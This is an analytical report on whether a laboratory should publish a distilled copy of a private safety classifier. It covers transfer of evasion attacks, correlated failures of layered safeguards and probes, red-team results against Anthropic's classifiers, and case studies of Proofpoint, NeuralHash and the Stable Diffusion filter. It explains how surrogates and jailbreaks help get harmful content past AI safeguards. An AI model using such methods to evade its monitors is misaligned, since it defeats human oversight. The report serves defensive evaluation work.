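A laboratory can also leave the student as it is and guard its product with a classifier other than the one that taught the student. Ideally this private classifier and the public student would agree on clear cases but make mistakes on different inputs, so that an evasion found on the public model would seldom work on the private one.

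Very high agreement between the public and private classifiers is a bad sign. If each is right 95% of the time, as in the earlier example, agreement on 100% of inputs means they make exactly the same mistakes, and agreement on 90% means they share none. The laboratory wants agreement near 90%, but distillation pushes the student towards 100%.

### Two chances to catch a message

Suppose an attacker has collected harmful messages that pass the public model, and each of two stages in the private system would miss a tenth of them. If either stage can block a message and the two fail independently, one message in 100 (0.1 × 0.1) gets through. If they fail on exactly the same messages, one in ten gets through, and the second stage blocks no additional messages.

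Real systems usually fall somewhere between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, give the share that passes both stages as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that pass each stage and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.5 lets through 5.5% of the messages. Even a correlation of 0.1 lets through 1.9%, nearly twice as many as independent stages would.

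When a cheap model reads everything and escalates only suspicious messages to a strong one, an attacker has to fool only one of them, because a message that passes the cheap model never reaches the strong one. If each model independently misses a tenth of the harmful messages it sees, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% get through, compared with 10% for the strong model alone. If the cheap model misses only 1%, the total falls to about 11%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn about this weakness in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, although their own two-stage system sometimes did slightly better than its strong model alone. They think this was because the cheap model screened out many false positives that the strong model would have flagged. Their test didn't include attackers trying to fool the cheap model.

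### Why different gradients are not enough

Researchers who work on image classifiers have tried to train models to fail differently. *TRS* (2021) proves bounds on how often attacks transfer between two models, using the similarity of their gradients and their smoothness. A model is β-smooth if moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd, so a smaller β means a smoother model. For a targeted attack, the lower bound has roughly the form

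transfer ≥ C − k√(1 − S),

where S is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients on any input, and C and k are positive numbers that depend on the models. More similar gradients guarantee more transfer. The paper's upper bound also rises with gradient similarity, and it is tighter for smoother models.

Low gradient similarity at one point is not enough because the gradients can turn as the input changes. Suppose the private classifier gives a message a raw score of 1, and its gradient is at right angles to the student's. A tiny step against the student's gradient barely changes the private score. But over a longer step of length e, the private gradient can turn, and the score can fall by as much as βe²/2. If β is 0.5, the attacker needs a step of at least 2 to reach the boundary. If β is 8, a step of 0.5 might be enough, which is no longer than the step an attacker who knew the teacher's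 weights needed in the earlier linear example. A jagged boundary can also run very close to a smooth one while the two classifiers' gradients point in different directions almost everywhere.

Smoothness alone doesn't protect the private classifier. When two models have similar gradients, making the models smoother raises the guaranteed transfer of attacks between them, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that smooth surrogates are useful to attackers. A laboratory that smooths its private classifier by hardening it should also try to make that classifier's gradients differ from the student's.

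These bounds are hard to use in practice. They depend on the least or most similar gradients over all possible inputs, which nobody can measure for a large model. They also assume small continuous changes to the input, which are possible for pixels but not for words.

### Training image classifiers apart

*TRS* also describes a method for training an ensemble, a group of models that classify each input together. The method penalises similarity between the models' gradients, as well as large gradients near each training image. The similarity penalty uses the absolute value of the cosine between gradients, because otherwise training would push the gradients in opposite directions and the models would contradict each other.

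The table shows how often ensembles classified altered images correctly when the attacker had all their weights. Every method faced the same attack, which was allowed to change the digits more than the photographs. The 2019 method, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, also penalised similar gradients.

| Training method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
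|---|---|---|
| 2019 gradient-diversity method | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| DVERGE (2020) | 69.2% | 37.1% |
| *TRS* without the smoothness penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Full *TRS* method | 93.0% | 50.5% |

Adding the smoothness penalty turned complete failure into the best results in the table. However, an attacker with only a public student would not have the private model's weights, so transfer between ensemble members is closer to the laboratory's problem.

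Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured that transfer directly in *DVERGE*. For each model, they made images that looked like one object but produced internal features the model associated with another. They then trained the other models to classify those images by what they looked like. In a three-model ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one model also fooled another. The figure was 60% to 70% with an older method, and more than 80% between two of the three models with the 2019 gradient-diversity method.

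The method spreads weaknesses among the models without removing them. Yang and colleagues report that their ensemble still resisted attacks poorly when the attacker had its weights or could make large changes to the input. They also trained all the models together, whereas a laboratory that has already published a student can change only the private classifier. It could train that classifier on messages that fool the student, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether this would reduce the transfer of attacks as much.

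No published work seems to test either method on text safety classifiers. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) treats tokenisation, architecture and word representations as the important differences between text models. A laboratory can vary all three without computing a gradient, but it would still need to check that the resulting models make different mistakes.

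### Layers that fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran such a check on seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, attacking each one separately with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a guard model, a filter for improbable text and two probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlation between failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, which can produce correlations this high even without shared weaknesses. Two independent runs of the attack on Vicuna with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. After the researchers adjusted for how easy each request was to get answered, the average correlation fell by 71%.

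All seven safeguards also received the same 800 adversarial prompts. The guard model blocked 786. The text filter and one of the probes blocked none, so their failures were perfectly correlated. A laboratory could see the same correlation if its private stage had a threshold too high to catch any attacks, and wrongly conclude that the stage shares the student's blind spots.

Testing the safeguards separately also overstated how well they worked together. Based on the separate tests, 47% of the requests should have gotten past all six safeguards other than the guard model, but 57% did when the attack targeted the six together. The best of the six alone let 65% through. With the guard model included, 2% got through, which was not significantly different from the 3% that got past the guard model alone.

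The seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, more than the 60% predicted from the separate tests. In this experiment, one strong classifier provided almost all the protection, and adding weak layers mostly increased refusals of harmless prompts. The guard model was also weaker against a second kind of attack, which got through 19% of the time.

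Using a different base model for the private classifier could make its errors less like the student's, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* found little transfer between guard models with different image encoders. But separately developed language models can still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong in one benchmark. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so the errors of a laboratory's best private classifier and a very good student may be more alike than those of two mediocre classifiers.

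*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found a similar pattern in legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

These were multiple-choice questions, where two models can choose different wrong answers. Two classifiers with only two possible verdicts always agree when they are both wrong, so a laboratory has to measure how often they are wrong on the same input. A safety system can also block whatever any one classifier flags instead of following the majority. This would help in difficult cases that only one classifier gets right, but honest users would face the false positives of every classifier in the group.

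### Reading signals outsiders can't compute

Anthropic's next-generation Constitutional Classifiers combine a text classifier with a probe on Claude, the model they guard. The first version, in 2025, had separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. It added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in Anthropic's sample of 5,000 conversations.

Anthropic then tried three designs. The first, an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the request, which helps when either looks harmless alone. The second puts a smaller classifier in front of the first, and the third, the production version, replaces that smaller classifier with a probe. The table compares them with a later implementation of the original design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological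 or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, original design = 100 | Vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
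| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Most of the last reduction in compute comes from replacing the first-stage classifier with a probe. In the two-stage version, the smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalates about 10% of traffic, so the total is about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger one on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction, as Anthropic reports.

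The probe escalates about 110 exchanges for every one that the system refuses. Escalating so many can limit the danger of a weak first stage, and it doesn't annoy users because the larger classifier checks those exchanges again. The system then combines the two raw scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

The red-team results are encouraging, but they are based on a small number of vulnerabilities. If the final system had been no better than the two-stage version, testers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about half the time. Even at the original design's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The rates are also harder to compare because the systems guarded different Claude models and Anthropic changed the test questions and rewards partway through.

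Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Participants in the prize programme had not found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The testing therefore does not rule out that someone could find one for the final system.

Probes could be especially useful to a laboratory that publishes a student. Someone with the student has access to the same text as the private system, but without Claude's weights they can't calculate Claude's activations or the probe's gradients. This protection is incomplete, because if the laboratory trains the student on the combined verdicts of the probe and classifier, the student can learn to imitate some of the probe's behaviour from the text alone.

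There is some evidence that probes make different mistakes from text classifiers. Anthropic scored about 7,000 old red-team exchanges with a probe and two text classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger text classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's did, even though the probe had been trained on another classifier's soft labels. Combining the probe with a text classifier also worked better than combining the two text classifiers, although Anthropic chose the weights that did best on the test set.

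Researchers disagree about how well probes resist attack. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. But Alotaibi and Ahmed's better probe caught 89% of plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna and none of the prompts optimised by their attack. With Llama-2 as the target, it caught 49% of the optimised prompts. Their attack could run the probe as often as it needed, which an outsider can't do with a private one. Their probe also read only one layer, while Anthropic's reads all of them, and Anthropic found that using fewer layers made its probe worse.

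*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The chosen probe missed 2.4% of prompts containing known jailbreaks, while the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 8.7%. On attacks that another language model had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. The two therefore had different strengths, and using Flash only when the probe was uncertain gave a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

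### How long a student stays informative

A student classifier reflects its teacher as it was when the student was trained. If the laboratory keeps improving the private classifier, it will fix some of the weaknesses the two share, but the downloaded student will still have them.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Sangfor updates a guardrail its customers use. When Sangfor's security team confirms a new kind of failure, language models generate about 4,000 examples, and software selects the ones most useful for correcting the current classifier's mistakes. The company then trains a new version from the original base model on all the data it has kept. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats.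 It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and people had to take over.

The researchers followed six updates in detail. The table shows the guardrail's F1 scores on five of the six threats. It omits the threat that the first update fixed, because there was no earlier update to compare.

| Threat | Original version | Last version before the fix | First version after the fix |
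|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% |

Each update fixed the problem it targeted but had much less effect on problems that Sangfor had not yet addressed. The guardrail was still weak against mathematical disguises after five updates. A student of the original version would probably have remained useful for predicting that weakness until the sixth update, then quickly become misleading.

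On six general safety benchmarks, no F1 score changed by more than about 3 percentage points between the original and final versions. Someone who studied the original might therefore still predict most of the final version's verdicts on ordinary content. F1 scores can't confirm this, and Ming and colleagues didn't test whether evasions of one version still worked on the next.

How long a student stays informative depends more on which weaknesses the laboratory has fixed than on how much time has passed. Sangfor learns about new threats from customers' traffic, its own tests and public research, so a weakness that an attacker finds offline with the student and keeps secret could survive many updates. But the laboratory has the same student, so it can search for weaknesses before publication and fix the ones that transfer.

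The retraining method also affects how differently the two classifiers fail. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a fixed jailbreak detector became less accurate as attacks changed, and proposed retraining it regularly on its own labels for new prompts. This avoids paying people to label every prompt, but the new detector is in effect distilled from the old one, so it may inherit mistakes that a public classifier distilled from the same old detector also has. Using new labels from people or a different model, or changing the base model, would probably make the two classifiers' mistakes differ more.

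A laboratory can undo much of this benefit by publishing a new student after every update, because each release would give attackers current information.

### Random verdicts

A laboratory could also choose at random among several private classifiers, or vary the threshold slightly. Someone with the student could then no longer predict every verdict on borderline messages, even if the student perfectly copied one of the classifiers.

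The weakness of this approach is that attackers can try again. If a message has a one-in-ten chance of passing each time, the probability that it passes at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If a classifier's verdicts are random and it has a 10% chance of missing a harmful message each time the message is sent, the chance that the message gets through at least once is 52% after seven attempts and 90% after 22. A fixed classifier that missed a tenth of harmful messages would still block the rest, however many times someone sent them. For dangerous instructions, where one success may be enough, random verdicts could therefore be worse than fixed ones with the same average error rate.

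Always giving the same verdict on an identical message has the same limit as fixing the noise in scores, because an attacker can change a word and try again. Account limits help more. If an account loses access after three flags, an attacker has a 27% chance of getting the message through before that, but may be able to open another account.

Random thresholds also don't stop harmful messages that score below the threshold's entire range. If the threshold varies between 0.7 and 0.9, a harmful message that the private classifier scores at 0.6 will always pass, and an attacker can use the student to look for such messages. An honest user whose comment scores 0.8 may have it rejected once and accepted later.

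Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a related defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each, runs each copy through the chat model and takes a majority vote. It reduced successful attacks on Vicuna from 74% to 65%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 8% to 20%. On Llama-2, it did not reduce successful attacks when the researchers compared the same prompts with and without it.

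## Does keeping a classifier secret protect it?

A private classifier with its own blind spots is useful only while outsiders can't study it. Many security researchers think it is a mistake to depend on secrecy, but some people who work on fraud and faked media reply that it helps even when it doesn't last.

### The argument for openness

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply this principle to machine learning. They advise anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret, but it should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A fixed list of random numbers added to a model's outputs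 is unsuitable, because an outsider can recover it by subtracting the expected outputs from the observed ones.

Keeping a classifier's weights secret gives weak protection, because outsiders can copy some of the classifier's behaviour by querying it, and retraining is slow. A private policy or threshold is quicker to replace, though outsiders can often guess at it.

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes giving a classifier a secret key. The attacker may know the architecture and the data and may see every output, but doesn't have the key. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) extends the idea and notes that other defences usually lack a secret that gives the defender an advantage. However, a key can't correct a classifier's ordinary mistakes, such as missing threats in a language it handles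 poorly.

People who favour openness also argue that outsiders find faults the developers missed. *WaveFake* (2021), which presents a dataset for detecting computer-generated speech, defends publishing detection research, arguing that people have to understand how to attack a system before they can protect it. In security, researchers normally tell the vendor what they have found and help to fix it. Secrecy also hurts small platforms, which may have no other source of good tools. ROOST wants safety infrastructure to be easy to audit and open to everyone, not only to the largest companies.

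### The argument for secrecy

For *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) consulted ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, research and human rights work about tools that detect faked media. They describe a dilemma in which wider access to a detector makes it easier to evade. They also object to people who, believing that obscurity is harmful, publish ways around detectors. Their reason is that efforts against fraud have often needed a period of obscurity to succeed.

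Leibowicz and colleagues base their argument partly on differences in attackers' skill. A few attackers can do original research, others can combine tools that researchers have built, and some can only use a finished app. Once someone publishes a working way to evade a detector, less skilled attackers can use it too. Secrecy may therefore stop many attackers even if it doesn't stop the best ones. They still want detectors to reach journalists and civil society groups, and conclude that no single level of access is best.

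The comparison with ciphers is also imperfect. A good cipher has no known weakness that would let someone read messages without the key, whereas a learned classifier always makes some errors, and knowing its weights makes those errors easier to find. Carlini and colleagues themselves report that other researchers soon break most proposed defences against adversarial examples. A laboratory therefore usually has to decide how to use a classifier that wouldn't remain secure after publication.

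Raising the attacker's costs can then be worthwhile. If an evasion costs c to find and works n times before the operator fixes it, and each use is worth v, it pays only when

n·v > c.

A spammer who earns 1 cent per message and gets 50,000 messages through before the filter changes makes $500. If keeping the filter secret raises the cost of finding a way past it from $100 to $1,000, the spammer loses money. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one success and may value it at far more than $1,000, so secrecy would delay them but not make the attempt unprofitable.

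### An email filter copied from its scores

Proofpoint, a company that filters email for other organisations, put numerical scores in the headers of messages. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* records that outsiders could use these scores to build a copy of the model behind them, then use the copy to learn how to write emails that scored better. This was possible even though Proofpoint's own weights stayed private. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, links the finding to a talk at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019 and to code on GitHub.

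NIST published the vulnerability on 30 March 2020. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the vulnerability 3.7, a low severity. The company said the copied score was an intermediate one that it did not use directly to block spam. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that the vast majority of its customers used a second engine that adjusted its scoring to each recipient. Proofpoint recommended a setting that would expose fewer scores to outsiders, and said customers could remove the scores from headers without weakening the filter.

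Proofpoint replied that it used several defences and changed them often, as advocates of openness recommend. But the company had an interest in playing down the problem, and much of the copied model could stay accurate even with new rules every five minutes. Proofpoint did not publish a test of how well the copy predicted what its full system would block.

None of these records describes a real attack that used the copy, but evasion in general was common. Harvey Mudd College's *Defending NLP Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that Proofpoint's classifiers often faced emails altered to fool them, and describes a student project for the company that tested defences. Microsoft (2026) reported a high-volume phishing campaign designed to get past email filters. With so many attackers already trying, it would be hard to tell which successes, if any, came from the leak.

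### NeuralHash

Platforms find known abuse images with perceptual hashes, which are algorithms that compute a digital fingerprint of an image. The fingerprint should stay the same, or nearly so, when someone resizes or compresses the image. Apple's NeuralHash and the matching algorithms that Facebook and Microsoft use are all perceptual hashes. A company that computes hashes on its own servers can keep the algorithm secret, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to compute the hashes on people's phones instead.

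*NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) reports that on 18 August a GitHub user published what they said was an implementation of NeuralHash. Within hours, someone else reported a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash. The algorithm was already in iOS 14.3, according to Schneier (2021) in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*. The list of hashes of known abuse images did not become public.

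Apple replied that the exposed version was not final and that it had designed the system to account for collisions. Apple would check an account only after about 30 matches. Then, 9to5Mac reported, a second algorithm on Apple's servers would look for false matches before a person reviewed the images. Apple did not disclose this second algorithm, so it still relied partly on secrecy after the first was exposed.

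A collision could cause a false positive, leading Apple to suspect an innocent person, but it doesn't help an offender hide an image. Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, so nobody had a chance to evade the finished system.

Outsiders found serious faults in NeuralHash. It produces 96-bit hashes, so there are 2⁹⁶ possible values. Because n images form about n²/2 pairs, random hashes of this length should start to collide after about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) images. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a 2026 paper by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, reports several collisions among only 2¹⁶ (65,536) unaltered photographs of faces. On faces, NeuralHash was therefore about as likely to collide as a random 32-bit hash. The paper also reports that NeuralHash often gave different hashes to images that should have matched.

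Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* reported two pairs of unaltered images with exact NeuralHash collisions on 19 August 2021, a day after the implementation appeared, although researchers in 2026 called their own such collisions the first anyone had demonstrated. Apple reproduced the 2026 results and told the researchers it was investigating solutions. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and the company has not disclosed what it is for.

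### The hidden categories in Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, to the public in August 2022. Its safety filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a phrase that describes it. The filter blocked an image if

cos(image, conceptᵢ) > tᵢ

for any of 17 concepts, each with its own threshold tᵢ. The developers published the code and the numbers for each concept, but not the words.

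In October 2022, Rando, Paleka and colleagues reported in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that they had recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex. The filter became stricter when an image resembled any of three more concepts, all depictions of children. It did not check for violence or gore.

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content, and did not mention attackers. The case is therefore a weak test of whether secrecy prevents evasion, but it is better evidence of how secrecy harms honest users. A developer who added the filter to a children's app had no documentation showing that it would let gory images through. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 attempts to generate a harmless picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in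 a swimsuit, but none when the researchers used Joe Biden's name instead.

Outsiders had little time to find these faults before the public release. Stability AI first gave researchers controlled access for 12 days, but included the filter only in the last three.

Rando and colleagues also generated sexual images that the filter passed, but they did not measure how often other users did so. The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. Rando and colleagues recommended that companies document their filters, keep a public list of known failures and name a contact for people who find new ones.

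### An open algorithm and a closed one

Facebook published its image-matching algorithm, PDQ, in August 2019, along with a similar one for video. Davis and Rosen (2019) wrote in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* that smaller developers and non-profits could use it to find abusive content, and that companies could exchange hashes more easily if they used the same algorithm. PDQ was one of several matching tools Facebook used, so an image that got past it might not get past the others. The company was also working with four universities on ways to detect images that people had altered to avoid its systems.

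The hash lists stayed private when PDQ was published. Companies can add to the lists at any time, which makes them a little like a replaceable key. But a new entry doesn't help if someone can alter an image enough that its hash no longer matches.

Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, is the main closed alternative. Microsoft has never disclosed the algorithm, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that several leaks have let researchers run equivalent code. Small platforms found it harder to get matching tools through official channels, where ROOST describes scarce documentation and opaque access procedures. Secrecy therefore kept some of PhotoDNA's intended users from getting it, but didn't stop anyone willing to use leaked code from testing images in private.

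Secrecy also made PhotoDNA's accuracy hard to check. In 2023 the European Commission repeated an estimate that PhotoDNA had at most one false positive in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, and found no explanation of how he had reached it. If the figure refers to pairs of images, the first false match should appear after about 300,000 images. The researchers found very similar hashes for different faces after roughly 25,000 to 130,000 images, depending on how similar the hashes had to be. Faces resemble one another more than most images do, so the false-match rate on ordinary uploads may be lower. Microsoft has begun discussing fixes with the researchers.

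PhotoDNA may be difficult to replace. A new algorithm would need new hashes of the original abuse images, and few organisations can legally hold those images. Hundreds of companies have also built their systems around PhotoDNA. Its secrecy is therefore a poor substitute for a cryptographic key, which is easier to change.

In August 2026, seven years after PDQ was published, OpenAI still recommended it to developers, so publication had not made it useless. This doesn't show that PDQ resists evasion as well as PhotoDNA. None of these sources compares how often offenders get past each one, and developers may choose PDQ simply because it is free and easy to obtain.

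### Publishing error rates

A laboratory can publish a classifier's error rates and keep the classifier private. François, Mitchell and colleagues called for this in April 2026 in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. A platform that knows which kinds of images its classifier tends to get wrong can send them to human reviewers or add another tool. Without that information, they write, safety teams set thresholds badly or give up on a tool.

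They also consider the objection that such information helps offenders. They answer that attackers find weaknesses anyway, and that a system should have enough layers to survive the failure of one. This is a better argument against relying only on secrecy than against using secrecy as one layer among several.

OpenAI published its model card for the child-safety classifier on 16 November 2026. Eight days later, Rodriguez and colleagues argued that the card had advanced child safety, because organisations could now use the classifier more effectively and developers could see what to improve. They note that greater openness has reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition. Eight days was too short to observe any such improvement in this classifier, so their argument depends on what platforms and OpenAI can do with the card's figures. They think fear of criticism or legal liability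 is a major reason companies don't publish such figures.

Error rates reveal far less than weights do, but a breakdown by category can still help an attacker who can choose among the categories. Suppose a text classifier catches 95% of threats in Spanish but only 60% in Yoruba. An attacker who knows this and can write in both languages will choose Yoruba and need an average of 2.5 attempts per success instead of 20.

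As with a published student, outsiders learn most from the rates when they can't already query the classifier. If they can, they could probably find the same gap with a few dozen messages. A laboratory could report only an overall average until it had fixed the weakness, but then platforms with many Yoruba speakers wouldn't know they needed extra reviewers.

Published rates can also show how well private layers work together. OpenAI's safety report on ChatGPT Images 2.0 defines separate detection rates for a filter that checks prompts and one that checks finished images, and gives the share of forbidden images that only the prompt filter caught. If the image filter catches 80% of forbidden images, the prompt filter catches 50%, and 8% are caught only by the prompt filter, then together they catch 88%, compared with 90% if they made mistakes independently. An outsider can calculate that both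 filters miss the same images slightly more often than they would by chance, without learning which images those are.

### Evasions that leave no record

When someone evades a classifier, the operator may find out only if a user complains or another system catches the attempt. PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, describes an attempt to get phishing websites past a detector, where other parts of the detector identified the sites. Attempts that are caught this way are easier to document than evasions that succeed completely.

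Even a large increase in evasion could go unnoticed. Suppose 10,000 harmful emails get past a filter each month and users report 1% of them, or 100. If a leak raises the total to 12,000, reports rise to about 120. But even with no change in evasion, the number of reports in two months would differ by 20 or more about one time in six, so the operator couldn't be confident that evasion had increased.

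The lack of recorded attacks on Proofpoint therefore doesn't show that the copied model was harmless. The leaks of NeuralHash and PhotoDNA also don't show that secrecy usually fails, because classifiers that stay secret don't become famous cases. How much secrecy reduces evasion is still an open question.

The evidence about faults is much stronger. Stable Diffusion's filter did not cover violence, and hiding its categories did not fix that. Keeping PhotoDNA closed let an unexplained accuracy figure circulate for years. A laboratory that keeps its classifier private therefore still needs outsiders to test it, and should publish enough of the results for users to know what it misses. It also needs a plan for a leak, particularly if the classifier guards against catastrophic misuse.

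## How could a laboratory measure the leak before it publishes?

No laboratory or public body appears to have published a test for deciding whether to release a student of a private classifier. The test below combines measures already established in research, such as transfer rates and membership tests, and developers already red-team their safeguards before launch. The new parts are comparing three groups of attackers to isolate what the student adds, and using all the results together to decide on a release. Nobody seems to have tried this on a safety classifier.

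Existing guidance covers safeguards more generally. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, sets out five steps in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, documents evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

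*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use such evidence to decide whether to deploy an AI assistant. Red-teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take. From this it estimates the risk of deploying the assistant, subtracts the risk that already exists without it, and deploys only if the difference is below a threshold. A laboratory can do the same subtraction for a student, but it has to allow for the classifiers attackers can already download.

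### Three groups of testers

The laboratory recruits skilled testers and randomly assigns them to three groups. Each group tries to get harmful messages past the teacher with the same time, money and number of queries. The query group has only the same access as the public. The control group also gets an unrelated public classifier of about the same size and accuracy as the student, and the student group gets the candidate student in place of that classifier.

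The laboratory needs the control group because almost any competent classifier lets an attacker practise offline. If it compared only the student group with the query group, it would overstate the leak by including help that attackers can already get elsewhere. The difference between the student and control groups estimates what the release would add. The student and control classifiers should be similar in size and complexity, because both can affect transfer even when a surrogate has learned nothing from the teacher.

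To find out how much of the leak comes from distillation, the laboratory could add a fourth group using a model that has the student's design but never learned from the teacher. Ojha and colleagues made a similar comparison on ImageNet photographs. Images they had altered to fool a large teacher also fooled its distilled students 48% to 52% of the time and an undistilled student 44% of the time, so distillation accounted for 4 to 8 percentage points.

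Attackers will use whichever public classifier helps them most, so the laboratory should try several as controls and keep the one that helps attackers most. It can't rely on a published transfer rate, because these range from under 4% between the guard models in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* to about 82% from a chat model to guard classifiers in *Less Diverse, Less Safe*.

All three groups should also have current AI agents, since outsiders have them. In October 2026 AISI reported testing whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information, and discussed what this means for restricting access to them. Similarly, if an agent could build a good surrogate from public information, releasing the student would help outsiders less.

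### Five measures

**Agreement** is how often a classifier gives the same verdict as the teacher. The laboratory should measure it separately on ordinary inputs and on borderline ones, such as those the teacher scores within 0.1 of its threshold. Suppose 2% of comments are borderline, and the student agrees with the teacher on 80% of these while the control agrees with the teacher on 60%. This 20-point gap changes agreement over all comments by only 0.4 points, so the student's advantage in revealing the decision boundary would be hard to see in an overall figure.

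**Transfer rate** is the share of altered inputs that fool the teacher, out of those that fool the surrogate. The query group has no surrogate, so this measure compares only the other two groups. Testers should be free to keep altering an input after it fools the surrogate, as an attacker would.

**Queries saved** shows how much less an attacker needs to interact with the teacher:

queries saved = 1 − (queries per evasion with the student) / (queries per evasion with the control).

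Queries per evasion is the total number of queries sent to the teacher, including those from failed attempts, divided by the number of successful evasions. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) used this average to compare attacks on image classifiers with and without surrogates. For one classifier of digits, surrogates cut the average from 1,610 queries to 282. For a hardened classifier of small photographs, ordinary surrogates reduced it by less than 4%, but hardened surrogates reduced it by about 20%.

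Surrogates can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs even when few inputs transfer. In Suya and colleagues' ImageNet test, only 3.4% of the altered images fooled the target immediately, but the surrogates still reduced queries per evasion by 23% to 32%. A laboratory that measured only the transfer rate would have missed that reduction.

For membership inference, the laboratory should record the attack's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) criticised earlier papers for reporting results at false-positive rates of 3% to 40%, and showed that one existing attack identified no members at 0.1%.

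Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, describe a way to measure the leak with fairly little computation. They trained 64 models and planted 500 canaries, each in the training data of a random half of the models. The canaries were images with random wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them. An attacker who guesses whether each model trained on each canary makes 32,000 guesses, half of them about canaries that the model did not train on. A false-positive rate of one in 1,000 therefore means 16 mistakes, which is enough to measure.

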